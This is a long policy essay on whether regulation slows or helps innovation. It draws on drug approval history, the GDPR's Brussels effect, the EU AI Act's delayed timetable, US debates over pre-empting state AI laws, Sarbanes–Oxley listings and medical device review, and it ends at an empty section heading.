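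Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that new medicines were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug works. In the classic study of the change, published in 1973, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, and he attributed the whole fall to the law. He thought that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs under the old system, and that the law therefore saved patients little while depriving them of medicines that would have helped them. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug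 purchases.

The fall had begun before 1962, however, and other countries shared it. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and L. G. Thomas reported that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the stricter American law could explain the additional halving in the United States, which is still a large loss. Peltzman also seems to have overrated the old market. By 1984, the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective in its review of medicines it had approved on safety alone.

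*Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), by the University of Toronto law professor Ariel Katz, uses the economics of hidden quality to defend the approval system. Patients and doctors cannot tell from a pill whether it works, so FDA approval certifies that it does. Katz argues that this supports innovation by giving true claims about a drug commercial value. Peltzman counted the drugs that the law kept off the market, but his method did not credit the law with any drugs that companies developed because buyers had come to trust new medicines.

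Katz's argument is legal and theoretical, and he did not measure how many drugs FDA approval had encouraged firms to develop. It is convincing for medicines because patients benefit from knowing that a drug works. But it holds equally for foreign firms, since the FDA applies the same test to a Swiss drug as to an American one, and an approved Swiss drug earns the same trust.

### Why approval favours large firms

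In 1990, Thomas compared the 1962 law's effects on small and large American drug companies. Research productivity fell severely at the small companies. Large ones lost far less, and they gained sales because fewer competitors remained.

A hypothetical example shows how a rule can help a country's leading firm while shrinking its industry. Suppose one large firm earns $600 million a year before approval costs and eight small firms earn $50 million each, for a total of $1 billion. A new approval system then costs every firm $60 million a year. Each small firm would lose $10 million a year, so all eight close. If the large firm wins all their customers, it earns $940 million after paying for approval, $340 million more than before. If half of those customers go to a foreign supplier instead, the large firm still gains $140 million and can sincerely report that the rule made it stronger, but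 the country's industry has shrunk from $1 billion to $740 million.

Katz's effect could cover the small firms' losses, but in this example buyers would have to spend at least a fifth more on approved products. Delay makes matters worse for small firms, because a large company has income from its existing products during a review, while a new one has only its investors' money.

Thomas made the case for strict approval in 1994 by comparing Britain with France. After thalidomide, Britain set up an expert committee to review the safety of new drugs, and the government let companies earn a reasonable return on what they invested there. France kept drug prices low and favoured products made at home, and French companies responded by making many small variations on existing medicines, which they sold mainly in France. In Thomas's account, the demanding British system drove out weak companies and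 pushed the others to develop drugs that could sell anywhere. Glaxo's ulcer drug Zantac became the best-selling medicine in the world in the 1980s.

This is the closest thing to evidence for the strong Porter hypothesis in medicines. It concerns national industries, where Cohen and Tubb also found positive effects more often. But it compares two countries that differed in many other ways, including prices, universities and openness to foreign companies. Britain's rules were also strict only by comparison with France's. In the 1960s, many new medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. A moderate rule applied quickly may have helped British firms more than the American rule would have.

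Small drug companies eventually recovered in the United States. Biotechnology firms, many of them tiny, have discovered more than half of the new medicines the FDA has approved in recent years. They usually reach the market by selling or licensing a promising drug to a large company that can pay for the final trials. A patent makes this possible because it defines exactly what the buyer is getting and prevents others from copying it.

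### What approval would mean for AI firms

A developer of advanced AI could not easily follow the biotechnology firms, since much of its knowledge is a trade secret or is held by staff who can leave. Approval would therefore probably strengthen the few companies that already lead. The usual remedy is a threshold. If approval applied only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, as Jérémie Harris proposed to the Canadian committee, the cost would fall on companies that can afford it, and small firms that build products on other companies' models would pay nothing. But a threshold would not help a new company trying to compete with the leaders, because it would have to train a model above the threshold before it had earned much.

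Time matters more than money here. Drug companies typically have about twelve years of patent protection left when a medicine reaches the market, so a ten-month review uses up about a fifteenth of the time they could have sold it exclusively. An AI model that competitors can match in six months would be out of date before such a review ended. If the rule covered every model on sale in the country, foreign firms would also have to wait, but only there. Clark estimates that one hidden behaviour takes about a month to check, which suggests that a review could be much shorter than ten months if the regulator had enough skilled staff to start at once.

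A legislator who supports approval on these terms protects the leading firms' position as well as the public. That may help if the goal is to stay ahead of a foreign rival, because that contest depends mostly on a country's best companies. But it weakens the argument with members who distrust those companies. When Altman proposed licences in 2023, critics accused him of trying to shut out smaller competitors, and the history of medicines gives that suspicion some support.

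### Abiri's case that rules do little to slow innovation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, applies evidence of this kind to AI. Abiri is answering politicians such as Vice President JD Vance, who told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri argues that countries are giving up safety rules to win the AI race, and that this is unnecessary because well-designed rules can deliver both safety and innovation.

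Part of this argument is well founded. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and immigration policy than on data protection law. Abiri also cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who support the general point that regulation costs less than its opponents say.

Elsewhere in the article, Abiri claims more than the sources support. Abiri cites Cohen and Tubb for the claim that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". Their meta-analysis covered 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness, and most often found no significant effect. The number 58 matches the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found a positive effect, but only on green innovation. Abiri also writes that the Porter hypothesis "demonstrates" a flaw in the opposing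 view, but a hypothesis cannot demonstrate a flaw, and the strong version of this one has failed most of its tests.

Several of Abiri's examples compare one form of regulation with another. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which selected companies try out new products under supervision, and these companies obtained authorisation 40 percent faster than under its usual process. The median FDA review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Both examples show that a regulator can work faster, which is useful to anyone designing an AI agency, but they don't show how fast the companies would have moved if they hadn't needed approval. The FDA's figures also leave out the years of trials before review. The sandbox companies later raised much more money than others, but investors may have liked them for the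 same reasons the regulator chose them.

The evidence that Abiri presents as specific to AI is even weaker. In one survey, 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth in digital assets, which are mostly cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that data standards had cut the time it needed to approve outside data by 58 percent, but it adopted those standards on its own initiative.

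Abiri claims that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. California's rules did help Tesla. In 2020 it earned $1.58 billion by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers that needed them to meet emissions rules, and it would have made a loss without that money. The credits moved money from established companies to a new one, the reverse of what drug approval did. This contrast is perhaps the best sign that a rule's design decides whom it favours. But other carmakers paid for Tesla's gain, so its success does not show that the industry recovered what it spent on compliance. BYD is Chinese and sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in 2025, so it is a poor example for an American legislator who wants to stay ahead of China.

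Abiri reports two drawbacks of strict rules that fit the history of medicines. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE chatbot for about six months while they completed a security assessment, although most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks. A six-month delay would erase the American lead over DeepSeek that Clark reported. Abiri also accepts that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, that 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and that many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

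## The argument that the first country to regulate sets the world's rules

Legislators who want their country to regulate first say that other governments will copy the rule, and that foreign competitors will then face costs home firms have already paid. In effect, they promise home firms a way to recover the cost of regulation abroad. Small American banks, by contrast, could not recover the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act from customers in other countries.

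The argument is that early rules spread abroad and that home firms profit when they do. Speakers tend to offer evidence for the first claim and leave the audience to assume the second.

When other countries copy a rule, firms in the place that first adopted it may gain an advantage over some foreign competitors but not others. Suppose a software firm in Lyon and a much larger one in California both sell in the European Union, and each spends €5 million adapting to a new EU rule. Three years later Brazil copies the rule. Neither firm has to spend more, but a Brazilian firm that never sold in Europe now has to spend €5 million. The Lyon firm has gained an advantage over the Brazilian firm but not over the Californian one, which can also spread the €5 million over far more sales. EU rules often spread because large foreign companies comply in order to reach European customers, and those companies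 then have the same head start as European ones.

### What members of the European Parliament promised

When the European Parliament debated its version of the AI Act on 13 June 2023, several of the most prominent speakers expected the law to spread (verbatim record, European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission called it "a chance to put a big line under the Brussels effect", meaning the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Her fellow commissioner Thierry Breton saw a chance to establish a world standard step by step. Deirdre Clune, an Irish member from the centre-right, thought the law could become "the de facto global approach to regulating AI". Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, had just spent a week in Washington, where she most often heard that the Americans were lagging far behind the EU.

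Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who steered the bill with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, said that the rules would "inevitably be a model for other jurisdictions". He also said that supervised test schemes would make start-ups more competitive and increase trust in their products. This second claim repeats the trust argument, which does not depend on other countries copying the law.

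Legislators made the profit claim more openly on 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote. Clune said that legal certainty and a level playing field would put Europe "at the forefront of global innovation" (European Parliament, 2024). Carlos Zorrinho, a Portuguese Socialist, wrote that the act, together with the EU's other digital laws, gave European industry competitive advantages. Neither named a product or market in which a European firm would gain.

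Tudorache had become less sure that the rules would spread on their own. He said the EU should play its part in the world "not just by making the rules, but also by exporting them", and should put all its diplomatic and political clout behind the European model. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian Christian Democrat, thought the law could become a worldwide norm but asked for enough money to enforce it. Breton was more confident, and after Parliament adopted the act by 523 votes to 46, he posted that Europe was "NOW a global standard-setter in AI", as Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported.

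### The members who doubted it

Most doubters attacked the second claim rather than the first. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, said in the 2023 debate that the Commission had once planned for both excellence and trust in AI, but that only trust had survived into the bill. In 2024 he said the law would suit a leading AI nation, which the EU was not, and that the EU should take care not to become the world's parking-ticket office. Pablo Arias Echeverría, from the Spanish centre-right, pointed out that European firms were competing with the United States, which placed no such limits on its innovators.

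Mihai Tudose, a Romanian Social Democrat, made the most precise objection in a written statement in 2023. He wrote that the EU was once again a champion of regulation without a matching record in innovation, and that the effect of its rules would depend overwhelmingly on its weight in the global AI industry. If he was right, Clune and Zorrinho had the order backwards, and a country needs strong firms before its rules can spread abroad. Alessandro Panza, an Italian from the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, supported the bill but suspected that the EU had chosen to regulate partly because it knew it could not match American and Chinese spending.

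Benifei partly agreed with the doubters. At the close of the 2024 debate he said that Europe could not lead AI development through regulation alone, and that it also needed a single capital market, joint investment and shared computing power. The law lost few votes over these doubts, perhaps because a member could accept all of them and still want the protections.

### The American version

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the United States should set the world's standards. She proposed encouraging a very broad distribution of American chips and AI technology while "asking our partners overseas to comply with the rules that we establish", according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Lisa Su, the head of the chip-maker AMD, agreed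 that allies should get American technology "with the appropriate controls in place".

The EU can offer foreign companies access to its buyers, much as Britain did when it made foreign ships in its ports obey the load line. Cantwell relied instead on access to American suppliers. Her method works only while customers abroad lack a good alternative, because a government that can buy similar chips or models elsewhere can refuse the conditions.

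Her version supports the profit claim more easily, because the sales come first and the standards spread with the products. It is weaker as an argument for safety rules. American companies can sell chips abroad whether or not Congress has passed safety rules, and the "standards" in her speech could be technical formats or terms of sale as easily as safety requirements. A legislator who uses the argument for a safety bill has to show that buyers would accept the bill's requirements along with the product rather than choose a supplier that omits them.

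### Whether the European data law spread

European legislators had a precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data, gives people the right to see and delete data held about them, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, in a 2012 article and expanded it into a book in 2020. She argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread when five conditions hold. Its market must be large. Its officials must be able to write detailed rules and enforce them. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them also meets the others. They must govern something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such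 as investment. And running one version of a product everywhere must be cheaper for a company than running a separate one for Europe. Bradford distinguishes companies that choose to follow EU rules worldwide from governments that write similar rules into law, often after companies that already comply have asked them to.

The GDPR influenced practice beyond its legal reach. Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. The sites, including those the law did not bind, sharply reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as those that track visitors for advertisers. In May 2018 Microsoft said it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers around the world.

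A month before the law took effect, Facebook instead moved some 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts under American law. Bradford's fifth condition explains the choice. If a company earned just one dollar more a year from each of those users under looser data rules, a single strict standard would cost it $1.5 billion a year, far more than keeping two sets of rules.

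Governments followed as well. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in 2017 and 162 in 2023. Many of the newer laws, such as Brazil's, borrow heavily from the GDPR. But most of the 120 were older than the GDPR, and a 1995 EU directive had already influenced many of them. The EU also gave other countries a strong incentive, because it lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Japan added extra safeguards for European data before it received that status in 2019. The first claim therefore has good support for data protection, though the EU encouraged imitation by offering easier trade.

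### Whether European firms profited from it

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU and American technology firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the first version of their study, later that year, they estimated that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to the American trend and that the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent, which together would mean that investment roughly halved. European start-ups raised a record amount in 2019, so any collapse did not last. The estimates cover only the law's first months and compare Europe with a booming American market, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

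Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run people would use apps about a third less than without the law. Many of the apps that left had few users, and people may have been better off without some of them. But developers cannot know in advance which new apps will succeed, so a fall in entry also removes some future successes. The store is global, and the study does not show how much of the loss fell on European developers.

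Peukert and colleagues, who came closer to testing the profit claim, found that every large supplier of web technology lost connections after the GDPR, but Google lost relatively fewer and increased its market share in advertising and analytics. In a hypothetical case, Google supplies 50 of every 100 connections and its rivals supply the other 50. If Google loses 5 percent of its connections and the rivals lose 15 percent, Google has 47.5 left and the rivals have 42.5. Google's business has shrunk, but its share has risen from 50 to about 53 percent. Europe wrote the law partly to restrain such companies, but it strengthened an American firm's position against its smaller competitors.

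Later research weakens this finding but does not reverse it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites and found that the sites used 15 percent fewer outside suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect, and that concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely.

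Two newer studies look at firms in general. Mert Demirer and colleagues used cloud-computing records to compare European firms with similar American ones. They reported in 2024 that the European firms had cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent, and calculated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by an average of 20 percent. The effect on total costs was much smaller, because data is only one of a firm's expenses. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies around the world by how much they sold to Europeans. In a 2022 working paper, they estimated that exposure to the GDPR had cut profits by 8 percent on average and by almost twice that at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

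None of this research measures the value of the privacy that Europeans gained, which was the purpose of the law, or rules out benefits that take more than a few years to appear. Its findings on competitiveness are fairly consistent. European companies sell a larger share of their output to Europeans than foreign companies do, so a European rule affects more of their business. Even the new market for compliance software did not clearly favour European companies, because one of its leading companies, OneTrust, is based in Atlanta.

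The first versions of the studies on investment and apps appeared before Parliament debated the AI Act in June 2023, but no speaker mentioned them. Tudorache and Voss referred to the GDPR as a source of mistakes to avoid. Voss mainly meant that member states had applied it differently.

### How the EU came to delay the AI Act

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness commissioned by the European Commission. He blamed Europe's weakness in technology on scarce capital, a fragmented market and regulation. By his count the EU had around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that limits on storing and processing data made it costly to build large data sets for training AI. A year later he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing its rules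 on high-risk systems, which covered uses such as hiring, education, border control and health.

The firms that were supposed to profit from being first wanted a delay as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Companies commonly ask to postpone rules, so the letter is weak evidence about the AI Act's long-term effects. But these firms were best placed to see any coming advantage over American and Chinese competitors, and they evidently did not value it enough to want the rules on schedule.

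On 19 November 2025 the Commission itself proposed a delay, as part of a package of changes to digital laws. Its main reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies were to follow to show that high-risk systems complied. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were ready, and no later than a set date in either case. Breton had told Parliament in March 2024 that these standards were a key element of Europe's role as a rule-maker for the world.

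Parliament and the national governments made the dates fixed. They also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, after a scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Proposal of November 2025 | Law now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |
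| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on intimate images without consent | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amended act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for hiring and similar uses would have started to apply. The amendments kept the risk categories and the duties on general-purpose models. The act is still in most respects the law that Parliament celebrated in 2024, but its largest section has yet to take effect.

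### The debates and votes of 2026

heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that early in the year almost every group in Parliament criticised the wider package and warned against weakening protections to suit large technology companies. The groups soon moved closer to the Commission on the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on the delay on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and approved the final text on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

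The fall in support does not mean that members had returned to the original timetable. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that 135 of the 174 abstentions in the June vote came from three groups on the right. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, all three thought the changes did not go far enough. Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, had said in the previous day's debate that his group would abstain for this reason. Among the French members, 57 of 73 abstained.

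The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. Its members and the Greens said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the act. Yet 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted in favour. They welcomed the ban on intimate images, and a single vote covered both the ban and the delay, so the total in favour overstates support for the delay.

In 2023, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, told the chamber that Europe must not let the Chinese communist state set the rules for technology. She later became one of the two members who negotiated the delay. Also that year, Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish member, welcomed Europe being the first in the world to write such rules. In 2025, as the commissioner responsible for technology, she presented the proposal to postpone them. Their positions were not necessarily contradictory, since a person can want Europe to write the world's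 rules and also want those rules to be workable.

### Which countries copied the act

South Korea came closest to following the EU. Its AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems. The penalties are light, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws in late 2025 that sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Peru had adopted a shorter law of this kind in 2023. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar categories in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

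Governments with larger AI industries mostly declined to follow the European law. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties. India published guidelines that year and decided against a new law, and Australia dropped its plan for compulsory safeguards. Britain relied on its existing regulators and kept postponing a promised bill. Canada did not revive its failed bill, which had much in common with the European law. The US Congress passed nothing comparable. Colorado adopted a law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed its start the following year.

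American officials also discouraged other countries from copying the first regulator's rules. Abiri writes that President Trump pressed allies to take a similar deregulatory approach and threatened to withdraw from international agreements on AI. He cites a writer who calls this the "Washington effect".

Bradford's conditions help explain why the AI Act has spread less than the GDPR. The AI Act has no equivalent of the EU's decisions on data transfers, so a government gains little from the EU by copying it. In many cases, the high-risk rules also do not meet her fifth condition. A company that sells recruitment software can document and test the version it offers in Germany and leave its Texan version unchanged. Developers have also held products back from Europe. In 2024 Meta decided not to release one of its more capable models there and blamed the unpredictable behaviour of European regulators.

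Rules on the most powerful models are harder to confine to one region, because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. When the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for such models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. If the signatories test their models to comply with the code, customers elsewhere benefit too. This is the best prospect for a Brussels effect in AI, but most of the companies that would gain from complying early are American.

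### Refuted or abandoned

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) described the big question as whether the Brussels effect would reach AI. Nobody can answer it yet for most of the act. No company has had to meet the high-risk rules, so foreign firms have had no compliance to extend to other markets, and there is no European head start to measure. Late technical standards, objections from European companies and opposing pressure from the American government led legislators to give up the promise of a world standard before anyone could test it. None of these reasons shows that early rules cannot spread.

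The profit claim is weaker, because the GDPR did test it. The law spread widely, as its supporters had hoped, but the available evidence shows European firms bearing more of the cost while large American firms kept or improved their position. Bradford argues that scarce capital and other policies harmed Europe more than data protection law did. That may mean the GDPR was not responsible for much of the harm, but it does not show that the law produced the advantage Clune and Zorrinho promised.

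Some members still say protection and competitiveness belong together. Fakti.bg reported that during the June 2026 debate Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist who had worked on the delay, called for AI on a European model that combines competitiveness, technological progress and fundamental rights. That hope is about Europe's own economy and does not depend on other countries following its rules. If the new dates hold, South Korea's law will have been in force for 22 months when the EU's rules on hiring and similar uses begin to apply.

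## The argument that one clear national rule attracts investment

Draghi objected to the AI Act partly because companies could not tell what it would require of them. American legislators make a similar complaint when they argue for national rules. They say that investors hold back when they cannot predict the rules, that fifty states writing different laws multiply the cost of complying, and that one national rule would remove both problems. Legislators who argue this way need to show only that firms prefer a known cost to an unknown one, not that safety increases sales.

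### Why uncertainty can delay investment

In an invented example, a company can spend $100 million now on an AI product for hospitals, and Congress will choose a rule in a year. Congress is equally likely to choose a light rule, under which the product would earn $160 million in today's money, or a strict one, under which it would earn $70 million. If the company invests now, its expected earnings are $115 million, a gain of $15 million. If it waits, it can invest only if the rule is light, which gives it an even chance of gaining $60 million, worth about $27 million today at 10 percent interest. So it waits, and half the time it never builds the product. If Congress had announced a moderate rule at the start, under which the product would earn $115 million, the company would have invested immediately.

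Certainty alone does not attract investment. If Congress announced the strict rule today, the company would be certain of the rule and would spend nothing. Uncertainty also delays investment only if the company loses little by waiting. If a year's delay halved its market, the product would earn only $80 million even under the light rule, so the company would do better to invest immediately, before knowing which rule would apply.

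AI developers seem to be in that position. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has backed Anthropic and Mistral, told a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025 that models change every three to six months, and that a company a few months behind is a long way behind. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, told the same hearing that private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 was 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's. Congress had passed no general AI law by then, and a House task force did not publish its recommendations on AI policy until that December. Uncertainty had therefore not prevented heavy investment, though a settled rule might have raised it further.

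### What a patchwork costs

Heather also cited an estimate that complying with one element of the EU's act costs a company €330,000, or about $350,000. If all fifty states passed entirely different laws that each cost that much to meet, a company selling in every state would pay $17.5 million. If the laws were nearly identical, and each one after the first cost only $50,000 to meet, it would pay $2.8 million. The argument therefore depends on how much the laws differ.

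The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the printed record of the May hearing, includes claims on both sides. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that state bills do not even define artificial intelligence the same way. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had told the subcommittee earlier that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes, a narrow subject. Several members said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. But most bills fail, and the National Conference of State Legislatures later counted about 100 AI measures that states had adopted that year.

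Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI law as a state legislator, asked Heather whether he had data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather repeated the European estimate and said he knew of no good figures for the Colorado law because companies did not yet have to comply with it. Bhargava could offer only his own experience. His digital assets start-up had struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers to work through the rules state by state. His account is credible, but it covers only one company in another industry.

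### One argument for two opposite laws

The argument can support a federal safety law, but it can just as easily support a federal ban on state laws with nothing in their place, since a guarantee of no rules is also predictable. A week before the May hearing, the full committee had approved such a ban. Its Republican majority had put a provision in a budget bill to stop states from enforcing laws aimed at AI for ten years. The House passed the bill the morning after the hearing.

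Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, defended the ban by arguing that investors making billion-dollar decisions need regulatory certainty. He denied that it was a gift to large companies, which he said could cope with a thousand state laws. He wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage". States could still enforce general laws against fraud. He said that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years, and he hoped it would push Congress to act within months.

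Democrats on the subcommittee did not defend the patchwork of state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts said that differing state laws were bad for innovation, business and consumers. Kathy Castor of Florida said that the majority was "putting the cart before the horse", and Kim Schrier of Washington told it to pass national protections before dealing with pre-emption. Bhargava, whom Obernolte had counted as a supporter with caveats, wanted a federal framework that required companies to produce documentation, so long as it was minimal. Nearly everyone in the room accepted the certainty argument, but this did not resolve their disagreements over pre-emption.

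Obernolte and Trahan disagreed about whether a ban on state laws would make Congress act. Obernolte pointed to data privacy, where states that had passed their own laws then resisted a federal one. Trahan thought that removing the state laws would remove the pressure on Congress. Thierer's own precedent supports her view. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

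A House Judiciary subcommittee returned to the subject on 18 September 2025, in a hearing the majority titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Thierer testified again. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law proposed that the federal government regulate how developers build models and the states regulate how people use them. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St Louis, defended the states and rejected the idea that law and innovation conflict. Frazier's distinction is more useful to a legislator than a general appeal to certainty, because it identifies which state laws a national rule would replace.

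Heather said in May that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. This weakens his own side's argument, because the AI Act does give 27 countries a single law, and he and Thierer had come to warn Congress against that law. Bhargava said that some of his firm's European companies had sent auditors material on three models and waited more than a year without a proper reply. These companies were under a single rule but still did not know their regulatory position.

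### Foreign companies and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Stock markets offer a test of whether strict national rules drive money away, because companies can choose which rules to accept. A Brazilian company can list its shares only in Brazil, or it can also list them in New York and follow American securities law. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required costly checks on the internal controls behind them. Foreign companies listed in New York had to comply too. Within a few years, Senator Charles Schumer of New York, who had voted for the act, and the city's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, were warning that New York was losing business to London.

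The economists Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz examined that claim in a 2009 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They followed foreign listings in both cities from 1990 to 2005. New listings had declined in New York, but they had also declined on London's Main Market, where the act did not apply. They then used characteristics such as size and growth to estimate which kinds of company list abroad. Changes in those characteristics explained the decline, leaving no shortfall to attribute to the act.

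In every year of the study, they also found that foreign companies listed on a New York exchange had a higher market value relative to their assets than similar companies that were not. This premium did not fall significantly after 2002. A London listing brought no premium in any year. An earlier paper by the same three economists estimated the 1997 New York premium at 37 percent.

Their explanation is that companies choose a strict market to prove their honesty. Suppose outside investors fear that the family controlling a company will divert 20 percent of its profits. They will pay only $800 million for a business worth $1 billion. If they trust American law to limit the diversion to 5 percent, they will pay $950 million. Suppose also that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act adds $3 million a year in costs, or about $18 million over ten years in today's money. The large company still benefits from listing,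 because its value rises by $150 million. A company worth $50 million would gain only $7.5 million, so it would stay away.

Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan found in a 2008 study that the act did not change how large foreign companies chose between American exchanges and London's Main Market, but small ones became less likely to pick Nasdaq over London's lightly regulated market for young companies. The premium may exist because better companies are the ones that list. Doidge and colleagues still found a premium after allowing for lasting differences between companies, but a company may also choose to list just as its prospects improve.

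This is some of the best evidence for any version of the compatibility claim, because it shows investors paying more for companies under a stricter law. It does not transfer easily to AI, because securities law protects the shareholder who pays the higher price, while rules against catastrophic AI risk mostly protect other people. Investors do care about some AI risks. Bhargava said his firm checks each AI company's data, training and outputs before it invests, but he described this as the firm's own practice, which no law had required.

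### Medical devices

Medical devices come closer to the American dispute over AI, because Congress has already replaced state rules with a federal one. In the early 1970s California began to require approval of new devices before sale. Congress passed a national law in 1976 that gave the job to the FDA and barred states from adding different requirements. The Supreme Court later ruled that the reach of that bar depended on how closely the FDA had reviewed a device. In 1996 it allowed patients to sue under state law over a device that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled an older one. In 2008 it blocked such suits over devices that had passed the agency's full review.

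Ariel Dora Stern, then an economist at Harvard Business School, used the FDA's records of high-risk devices to measure how much certainty this single regulator provided. In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, she found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the devices that followed it, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the later ones. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

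Stern found that review times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted for a given kind of device. Review times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they are least able to withstand the wait.

So a national law with pre-emption left the most inventive firms uncertain until the agency wrote down its requirements. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, are likely to be in a similar position to Stern's pioneers, since each new model may have abilities that no regulator has assessed. A legislator who uses the certainty argument for a federal AI law should therefore care as much about the agency's staff and published guidance as about the clause that overrides state laws.

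### The 99–1 vote

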